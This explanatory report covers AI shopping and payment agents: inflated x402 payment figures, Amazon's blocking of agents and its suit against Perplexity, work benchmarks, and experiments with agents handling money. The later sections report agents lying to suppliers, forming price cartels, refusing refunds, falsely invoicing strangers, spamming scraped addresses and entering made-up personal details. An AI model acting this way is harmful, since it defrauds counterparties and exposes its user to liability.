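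The small payments seem to be for supplies an agent needs for its work. AI models are the largest category, followed by data and search. Hardly anyone buys consumer goods such as cabin bags this way. FintecDaily gives possible prices of two cents for one answer from a model and eight cents for a piece of code. Noah Levine, an investor at the venture firm a16z crypto, paid 47 cents for all the data he used in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*.

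### Signs of artificial volume

Inflating these counts costs almost nothing. The company that processes an x402 payment usually covers the blockchain's fee, and the ledger doesn't show who controls a wallet, so someone can send a cent between their own wallets a million times and add a million payments to the total. TFTC notes that speculation in memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on internet jokes, raised the counts in late 2025.

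The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) quoted 75 million payments worth $24 million for a recent 30-day period. Levine examined a monthly figure that was also $24 million and found only $3 million of payments on the blockchain. An analyst at the data company Artemis then removed wash trades, in which people move money between their own wallets, which left $1.6 million. Levine's firm invests in cryptocurrency businesses, so he had no obvious motive to make the number smaller.

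Bitquery's $2.6 billion is the most inflated total. Nearly nine-tenths of it passed through one bridge, a service that moves money from one blockchain to another. By Bitquery's estimate, agents on Base and Polygon moved about $57,000 in the same month. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) counts only payments that x402intel could trace to a known seller, and reports $32,900 on Base in 30 days, from 5,620 buyers. That figure is a minimum, because x402intel could trace only some of the activity. The paper also cites a third party's figure of $1.24 million for the volume that payment processors handled, which x402intel did not verify.

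Agents probably spend between $30,000 and $1.6 million a month through x402, and the higher figure may include payments by ordinary scripts. Hodge concludes that most of the volume doesn't come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce. The tracking site ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* (2026) attributes 87% of the agent payments it tracks to 446 addresses, and about half of all paying addresses paid only once. The 446 addresses could belong to companies with useful agents, or to programs that pay themselves.

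Chainalysis' data also shows people refilling their agents' wallets after the first amount runs out, according to Grigera Naón. This is encouraging, because they would hardly do so if the agents bought nothing useful. But a refill doesn't prove that the seller delivered anything, and EconoTimes notes that the totals for Base can't prove it either.

### Purchases that nobody can count

x402 data also says almost nothing about ordinary shopping. If an agent buys the $60 bag in a normal browser with a stored card, the bank records a $60 payment to a shop, exactly as if the user had clicked the button. The shop may not know either. The public data is therefore most complete for a kind of payment that few consumers make, and missing for the kind that they probably make most.

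Stripe and Meta could count much of what Muse buys, because Link issues the card numbers, but neither company's launch announcement gives a sales figure. Instinct has disclosed what share of its users' purchases is travel, but it hasn't published a total. Forecasts of agent-made sales therefore have no measured starting point. Even a full list of purchases would not show how many the user would have made anyway, or how many the user approved without looking.

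### What a shop gains and loses

Suppose the bag costs the shop $42 to buy and deliver, so that it earns $18 on a normal sale, and the agent's provider takes a 5% commission of $3. An order from a customer the shop would never have reached adds $15 to its profit, while an order from someone who would have come anyway reduces its profit by $3. The shop therefore gains overall if more than one in six of the agent's orders come from customers it would never have reached.

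Now suppose the shop also earns $5 per order from ads on its own pages, which an agent doesn't look at. An order from an existing customer then costs the shop $8, and at least 35% of the agent's orders have to be new. A small shop could easily reach that. Amazon probably couldn't, because so many people already start their shopping there.

This explains most of the split over Muse. PayPal and Stripe charge for handling payments, so they earn money whichever shop makes the sale. Shopify sells software to shops that mostly need more customers. Ticketmaster is often the only official seller of a ticket, so an agent can't easily take the order elsewhere. When a user links an account, Ticketmaster also learns which customer the agent is working for. Amazon, by contrast, made $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's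 shopping AI agent* (2026).

Shops also lose information. A shop's website can record which bags a customer compared, how long they hesitated and what they rejected. If an agent does the comparing, its provider gets this information and the shop sees only the order. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Scot Wingo, who advises brands on selling through agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, which can buy things automatically.

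Fraud is a more sympathetic reason for refusing agents. Thieves test stolen card numbers with software that fills in checkout forms, and an honest agent in a browser fills in those forms too. One retail specialist quoted by PPC Land said such an agent "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". Automated programs now make more than half of all web requests. A shop can reduce fraud by blocking them all, but it will also turn away real customers. Signed identities such as Visa's would help, but only if agents use them.

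Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta had declined Amazon's request to be removed from the agent. Amazon says that Muse captures customers' login details and shops without identifying itself. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Both can be true, since Meta's computers store the password even if the model never reads it. Kitson (2026), in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*, reports that customers who try to use Muse on Amazon now get a message about access by an unauthorised agent.

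Before this block, Amazon had already stopped Google's Project Mariner and agents from ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity from reading its listings, according to the research firm EMARKETER. But Amazon doesn't object to all agents. In April 2026 it joined the council that oversees Google's shopping protocol, as did Meta. Amazon seems to want a say in which agents use its store and on what terms, and Shopify wants that too. Shopify requires agents that buy on a customer's behalf to include human review, and a developer cited by PPC Land says an agent needs approval from both Shopify and the individual shop to use the direct connection.

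Blocking agents may become more expensive for shops. Adobe found that visitors who reached American retail sites from AI services in early 2026 were about 42% more likely to buy than other visitors. A year earlier, they had been less likely to buy. These visitors were mostly people following links rather than agents making purchases, and people who ask an AI about a product may already be keen to buy it. But if agents start to bring such customers, shops that admit agents will get more new orders, and shops that block them will lose sales to those competitors.

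### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay out of parts of the site that require a login. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, says that Amazon accused Comet of breaking both rules and claimed that it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's. On 9 March 2026, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that the order was on hold by early April.

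On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction. The decision depended on what it means to "access" a computer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's page as any browser would. The assistant sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges therefore held that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal law or a similar Californian one. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" (*Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, MediaPost, 2026).

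On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon has lost its injunction but not the suit, which the appeals court sent back to the lower court.

The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service as a contract and block agents with software, and within about ten days of the September decision it was blocking Muse this way. The ruling also doesn't clearly protect Muse. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the result depends on how the tool connects, so courts may treat an agent on its provider's own servers differently. Muse's browser runs in Meta's data centres, so Meta's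 computer requests the page from Amazon.

Providers therefore have a legal reason to run agents on the user's own computer, as Dots can with permission. Shops would then find it harder to screen them. A shop can recognise data-centre traffic fairly easily, but an agent using the customer's browser and usual IP address looks much more like the customer.

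## Tests of whether agents can do paid work

A provider can earn a share of wages only if its agent does work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Researchers have built several tests of this, and the results vary widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 77 out of 100 on one set of everyday errands and 30 on another. Much of the variation comes from differences in how much information the agent gets at the start, how long the work lasts and what counts as success.

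### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes GDPval, the company's test of professional work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks based on real work products, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The AI gets instructions and reference files and produces one finished product. Other professionals from the same occupation compare it with a human expert's version, without knowing which is which.

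In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert on just under half of the 220 tasks in the comparison. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting that its own GPT-5.4 matched or beat the expert 83% of the time. Both figures measure graders' preferences, which can differ from correctness. A well-formatted legal brief can still cite the wrong case, and Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout.

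GDPval also suits AI because its tasks are clearly specified. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that models did well when they were given the instructions, the data and the formatting rules, but seemed weaker in occupations where someone has to work out what a client wants. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, and gives the example of a lawyer who needs to talk to a client before deciding to write a legal brief.

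OpenAI designed GDPval and sells some of the models the test ranks, so outside tests are a useful check. The testing company Vals AI runs its own evaluations of finance, software and other work. On 6 October 2026, its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 68.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 67.0%. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the first Dots, scored 63.1%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored 58.2%.

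The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human graders decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

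When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Some failures were crude, such as files that wouldn't open, or a house that changed shape from one drawing to the next. Those agents are now more than a year old, so 2.5% is not a good estimate of what agents can do today. The figure is still useful for comparing tests. GDPval had come out only about a month earlier, and AI matched experts on almost half of its tasks, so faster progress can't explain the difference between the two results.

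### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. Skilled people do each task and METR records their times. It then gives the same tasks, most of them in software, to an agent and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may spend ten minutes or all night on a task that takes a person two hours.

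In November 2025, METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, could complete tasks that take human experts 2 hours 42 minutes about half the time. A 50% success rate is a low standard for paid work. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, the same agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 40 minutes, and 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes.

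The estimate was also imprecise, ranging from 75 to 350 minutes. More capable agents are harder to assess, because an agent that passes nearly every task leaves few failures for fitting the curve. Adding longer tasks helps, but METR then has to find skilled people to spend days on each one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warned in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

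### Errands that take an hour and errands that take a month

OpenAI's *LifeVal*, published in November 2026, tests agents on everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork. OpenAI chose the tasks using surveys of how people spend their time, and asked 3,995 people where they would want an assistant's help. In one task, the agent has to find a flight from Chicago to Geneva on 9 March, with at most one stop, using the points on the user's credit card. The agent can use a browser and look through the user's past conversations.

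*OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박, 2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives the scores and costs extracted from OpenAI's charts. In the row for the high setting, all five models use the same level of reasoning, one step below the maximum.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | December 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
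| Average score, high setting | 49.3% | 73.0% | 77.4% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Average score, maximum setting | – | – | – | 82.6% | 82.5% |
| Estimated API cost per attempt, maximum setting | – | – | – | $9.65 | $20.04 |

Most of the improvement came by March. Astra costs about twice as much as GPT-5.6 for nearly the same score. The slower improvement since March may mean that the remaining tasks are hard, or that the graders' standards leave little room to improve.

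Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the rise in scores on OpenAI's LifeVal benchmark reflects broader ability. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, notes that OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or the grading code. The number of tasks is also unclear, since OpenAI's chart gives 169, while 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a Chinese article about the accompanying paper, gives 148. OpenAI also used LifeVal to decide what to improve in its models over the past year, so part of the rise may be specific to tasks like these.

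The grading may also be biased towards GPT-5.6, one of the two models that tie for the top score. According to 凤凰网, two AI graders built on GPT-5.6 mark the work, one checking that the agent really did what it reports and the other giving zero for illegitimate shortcuts. An AI grader may be lenient towards work that resembles its own, though there is no direct evidence that this happened. Human experts also carried out at least three rounds of review.

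*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and Evolvent AI, tests agents on tasks that last for weeks. It has 200 tasks, 20 in each of ten areas such as travel, renting and personal finance. Each task takes place in a simulated world with its own clock and imitation email, banking and booking services, and typically spans 29 days.

In one task, the user is taking their parents to Japan for 20 days. Nobody tells the agent that the mother's passport will expire too soon, or that the father needs a doctor's letter to carry his insulin on board. Later, a fraudulent email asks for a fee to speed up a visa. Flights can also change without notification, so an agent that doesn't check its bookings won't find out. About a fifth of the events in the test are unannounced changes like this.

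Simple programs then run a median of 58 checks per task on the bookings, messages and notes that the agent leaves behind, with more weight on serious failures. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 32.5 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 30.1. The test came out in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 scored 51 on shopping but only 25 on renting. It also got worse as tasks went on, passing 52% of checks in the first third of a task and 38% in the last third.

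Some of these failures may matter more to the graders than to a user. Almost no model passed the checks that required a particular kind of lasting record linked to earlier stages. The agents did write notes, but rarely in the required form. *VibeLifeBench* also compares AI models only with one another, so it is hard to know what a competent human assistant would score.

### Why the scores differ so much

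| Test | What the agent gets | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A full brief and files | Tasks where experts rate the product at least equal to a professional's | Just under 50% in September 2025, 83% in March 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files for a whole project | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% in October 2025 |
| METR's time horizon | Precise instructions, mostly for software | Task length at which half of attempts succeed | 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 |
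| LifeVal | A request and the user's history | Average score per task | 80.6% for a September 2026 model |
| *VibeLifeBench* | Background files, then weeks of events | Average share of weighted checks passed | 32.5 in August 2026 |

GPT-5.5 scored 77.4 on LifeVal and 30.1 on VibeLifeBench, two tests of everyday errands. The same model took both, so the gap can't reflect a difference in the model. On LifeVal it had to fulfil a request, while on VibeLifeBench it had to notice problems that no one had mentioned and keep a plan correct for a month. The tests also use different graders, so the 47-point gap doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the longer tasks are.

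凤凰网 reports that scores on LifeVal fell sharply when OpenAI's researchers removed the extra background supplied with the tasks. An agent that does well with a complete brief may therefore do much worse for a user who types one sentence.

Larger projects have more places where an error can spoil the whole result. A freelancer's client can't use eleven good drawings of a house if the twelfth shows a different house. The Remote Labor Index counts such a set as a failure, whereas a test that gives partial credit might score it above 90%.

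Partial credit can make an agent look much closer to finishing a task than it is. Suppose an agent passes each of a task's 58 equally weighted checks 95% of the time. Its average score is 95%, but if its errors are independent, it passes all 58 only about 5% of the time (0.95^58 ≈ 0.051). An agent that averages 80%, on the other hand, might do four-fifths of its tasks perfectly and fail the rest outright, which would be far more useful to an employer. LifeVal's average is compatible with either pattern, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 80.6% doesn't mean that it completes 80.6% of errands.

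### From cost per attempt to cost per usable result

OpenAI found in 2025 that models did GDPval tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts. OpenAI says these figures include only the model's running time and API price, not human oversight, further attempts or the work of putting the result to use.

Suppose a professional who costs $60 an hour would take five hours over a report, or $300. An AI attempt costs $3, which is 100 times less. Someone then spends half an hour ($30) deciding whether the report is good enough, and always judges correctly. If p is the share of attempts that are usable, and the employer keeps trying until one is, then

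cost per usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ p

An employer could instead try once and have the professional write the report if the attempt fails.

| Share of attempts that are usable | Try until one is usable | Try once, then do it by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $37 | $63 |
| 50% | $66 | $183 |
| 10% | $330 | $303 |
| 2.5% | $1,320 | $326 |

If half of the attempts are usable, the AI is between 1.6 and 4.5 times cheaper than the professional, rather than 100 times. If fewer than 11% are usable, it costs more than doing the report by hand. Most of the money goes on checking, so cutting the model's price barely helps. Halving the price of an attempt would lower the $66 cost to $63, while halving the checking time would lower it to $36. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* likewise counts time spent reviewing, correcting and repeating work in the cost of a successful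 task.

The column for repeated attempts overstates how much retrying helps, because an agent that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again. When Opus 5 attempted every *VibeLifeBench* task three times, taking the best of the three attempts raised its average only from 32.5 to 41.2. A real user would also have to work out which attempt was best.

One LifeVal attempt by GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort costs $20.04 at API prices, slightly more than a month of Dots on the cheapest plan. If running the model costs OpenAI a quarter of the API price, that plan's monthly fee covers about four such attempts. This helps explain why OpenAI now routes some of a Dot's tasks to a smaller model.

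A month-long task can cost even more. On *VibeLifeBench*, Opus 5 read an average of 30.2 million tokens per task and wrote about 325,000. At the Opus 4.7 prices that SemiAnalysis used, this would cost about $37 per task if 90% of what it read was stored text. That would be a low price for a month of a travel agent's attention, but Opus 5 passed only a third of the checks, too few to make it a bargain.

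### How agents do on the labs' own research

Tests use prepared tasks, but AI companies can also observe agents doing work their staff need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) is the most detailed example so far. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed.

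| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Doubling an agent's success rate can more than double its value. Suppose researchers give an agent a hundred three-hour tasks, spend half an hour checking each result and get nothing from the failures. At a 23% success rate, the agent saves them 69 hours of work, minus 50 hours of checking, for a gain of 19 hours. At 46%, it saves 138 hours and the gain is 88.

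The improvement may not all come from better agents, because OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Success rates between August and mid-October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 20% of the tasks to 60%, average success would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Learning what to delegate still benefits OpenAI, but another firm wouldn't get that benefit just by buying the same model.

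Few other firms could afford to use agents as heavily as OpenAI does. Its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at API prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays only the running cost, but an outside customer would have to pay the list price or negotiate a discount, so a task worth delegating at OpenAI might not be worth it elsewhere.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The 26% is a share of all the work, including work that nobody gives to Claude, with tasks weighted by the time people would spend on them. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers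 chose to delegate, so the two figures don't show which company is ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic are evaluating agents that they sell to businesses. They choose what counts as success, and only they can see the underlying records. Anthropic also relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work. But OpenAI published some unflattering results, including the 25% for serving code and its researchers' complaints about agents' poor judgment and "AI slop".

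In a partial outside check on Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But it had no comparison group working without AI, and The Rundown AI notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

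In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using the best agents for three months. But people who use AI every day can misjudge how much time it saves them.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

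The programmers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have taken 2 hours 23 minutes with it and believed they had finished in 1 hour 36 minutes.

The randomisation makes this strong evidence about those people, projects and tools, but it is weak evidence about programmers working on unfamiliar code and about agents in late 2026, which are far more capable. The programmers knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and the projects had high standards. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet later attempted some tasks from the same projects. Its code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 attempts that reviewers read closely was ready to use without changes. A programmer who accepts such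 code has to spend time repairing it.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect, but METR believed the true saving was probably larger, because the trial had become difficult to run.

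The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. AI probably helps most with those tasks. Suppose a developer's tasks are equally long, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest, for an overall saving of 30%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving is only 20%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

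Timing the work was harder too, because some developers had begun to work on one task while an agent ran another. This has become normal at OpenAI, where more than two-thirds of researchers run at least four agents at once at their daily peak, on average. If a researcher spends an hour supervising four agents, it is unclear how much of that hour to count toward each task.

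## Tests of how agents behave with money and accounts

An agent that writes a good report may still be a poor buyer. An agent with a payment card must deal with sellers, customers and strangers who want its user's money, but most tests of paid work don't include these people. Since 2025, several experiments have included them, some using play money and others real bank accounts.

### A shop run by Claude

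In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the equipment and restocked the fridge. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that it lost money.

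Many of Claudius's losses came from agreeing to customers' requests. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

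A second phase used newer models, gave the agent better tools and added shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks became rare, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its prices rose and customers waited longer, but the quotes were realistic.

Anthropic also made a second agent chief executive, partly to stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, the weakness Catalini and colleagues expect when one AI checks another.

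Claudius remained easy to fool. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law forbids this. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal then tested a version that started with $1,000. It ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock.

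These customers were trying to break the shop, so they succeeded more often than customers in an ordinary office would. But an agent shopping online will also meet people with a motive to trick it, including professional scammers. Anthropic suspects the underlying problem was that the models had been trained to be helpful and so did business like a friend who wants to be nice.

### Agents that drive a hard bargain

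Newer models are much harder to exploit, but some now exploit others. The best evidence comes from a simulation, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, with instructions to maximise its profit. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, restocks the machine and handles complaints. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms, and honest ones can go out of business. Andon Labs tells the agent that it will be scored only on its final bank balance.

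Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives results from September, averaged over six runs for each model.

| Model | Final balance | API cost of one run | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – | Joined or proposed price cartels in all six games against rivals |
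| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Small gaps in this ranking mean little, since Opus 5's average alone is uncertain by about $2,100 either way. Subtracting the cost of running the models shrinks Astra's lead over Sol from about $1,090 to $380.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied when it took the prices it had paid, lowered each by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. It also claimed that a relationship of about three weeks had lasted "months".

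Agents that sell in the same market may form cartels. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and the earlier Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which much simpler pricing algorithms also learned to keep prices high without any agreement, and evidence of the same behavior at German petrol stations.

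An agent can evidently be honest and still resist bad deals, but a provider that trains for one won't automatically get the other. Novak (2026) explains in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that Anthropic had dropped some training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents before it released Opus 4.8. Andon Labs thought this training had encouraged dishonest dealing. Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. Opus 5 then earned more and wasn't fooled by the scammers, but it lied and refused refunds. These results are some evidence that an agent has to be ruthless to protect its user's money, but Astra made the most money of all without lying.

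A user may not mind an agent that lies to get a lower price, but the supplier could cancel the order or sue the user, whose name is on the account.

### Real money and real customers

In simulations, customers turn up because the program sends them. Real ones have to be found, and agents have done badly at this.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven models got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing, and the experiment cost about $2,800 in model use and $360 in other spending. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its email providers blocked it. It then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, but an ordinary user away for the weekend could not have done so. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses from job seekers' posts on a forum and spammed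 them. Muse sat idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

Andon Labs began a tamer version on 30 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, and each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, and banned unsolicited messages. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours.

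| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

The losses listed on the page for Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* total $2,742, excluding the cost of running the models.

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned paying customers away. Neon needed less help, but it promised customers things it didn't have and twice entered made-up birth dates in sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

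Fable was closer to a working business than its loss suggests. It turned 1.7% of the clicks on its adverts into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, against the $1,710 it spent. If the extra orders cost nothing to fill, Fable would have roughly broken even within four days of launch, which few human founders manage.

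Both experiments are useful mainly as evidence of what agents do when they have money, a vague goal and nobody watching. They are not good forecasts of how an agent would do with an established business, because three days is very short, five businesses per model is a small sample, and each agent had to invent its own product.

### When each side has an agent

In December 2025, Anthropic tested how agents bargain for people by recruiting 69 of its employees for a week-long market in their own second-hand goods. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then negotiated every deal without human intervention or approval, with a budget of $100 per person. According to *Project Deal* (2026), the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants then exchanged the actual goods. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical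 to the one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also hid an experiment in the market. It ran four versions of the market in parallel, and only one counted. In two of the others, a random half of the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the rest on Opus 4.5, then the company's best. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the selling agent and $38 when Haiku was, with the same buyer and seller.

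Those differences are large for goods with an average price of $20. A person who sold ten things and bought ten through the weaker agent would be about $51 worse off on $400 of trade, or 13%.

People didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. This is a difficult problem for users because each deal looks reasonable by itself. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65.

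Telling the agent to bargain aggressively also had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got more mainly because they started with higher asking prices. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the results may not carry over to strangers, but against a professional seller the weaker agent would probably do worse.

### How agents choose between products

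When an agent shops alone, it can favour a product for reasons that have nothing to do with what the user wants. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) with a mock online shop. They randomised the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, so a product's position was unrelated to its quality. All the agents still favoured the top row, though different models preferred different columns. The agents were also less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. A seller's agent could gain a substantial share of the market by making small changes to a product's description to suit the buyer's agent.

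Suppose two cabin bags both fit the airline's limits, but the one in the top row of search results costs $60 and the one in the third row costs $48. An agent that picks from the top row spends $12 more than it needs to. The user can't see this mistake from the purchase alone. They would have to look through the other bags, which is the work they delegated to the agent.

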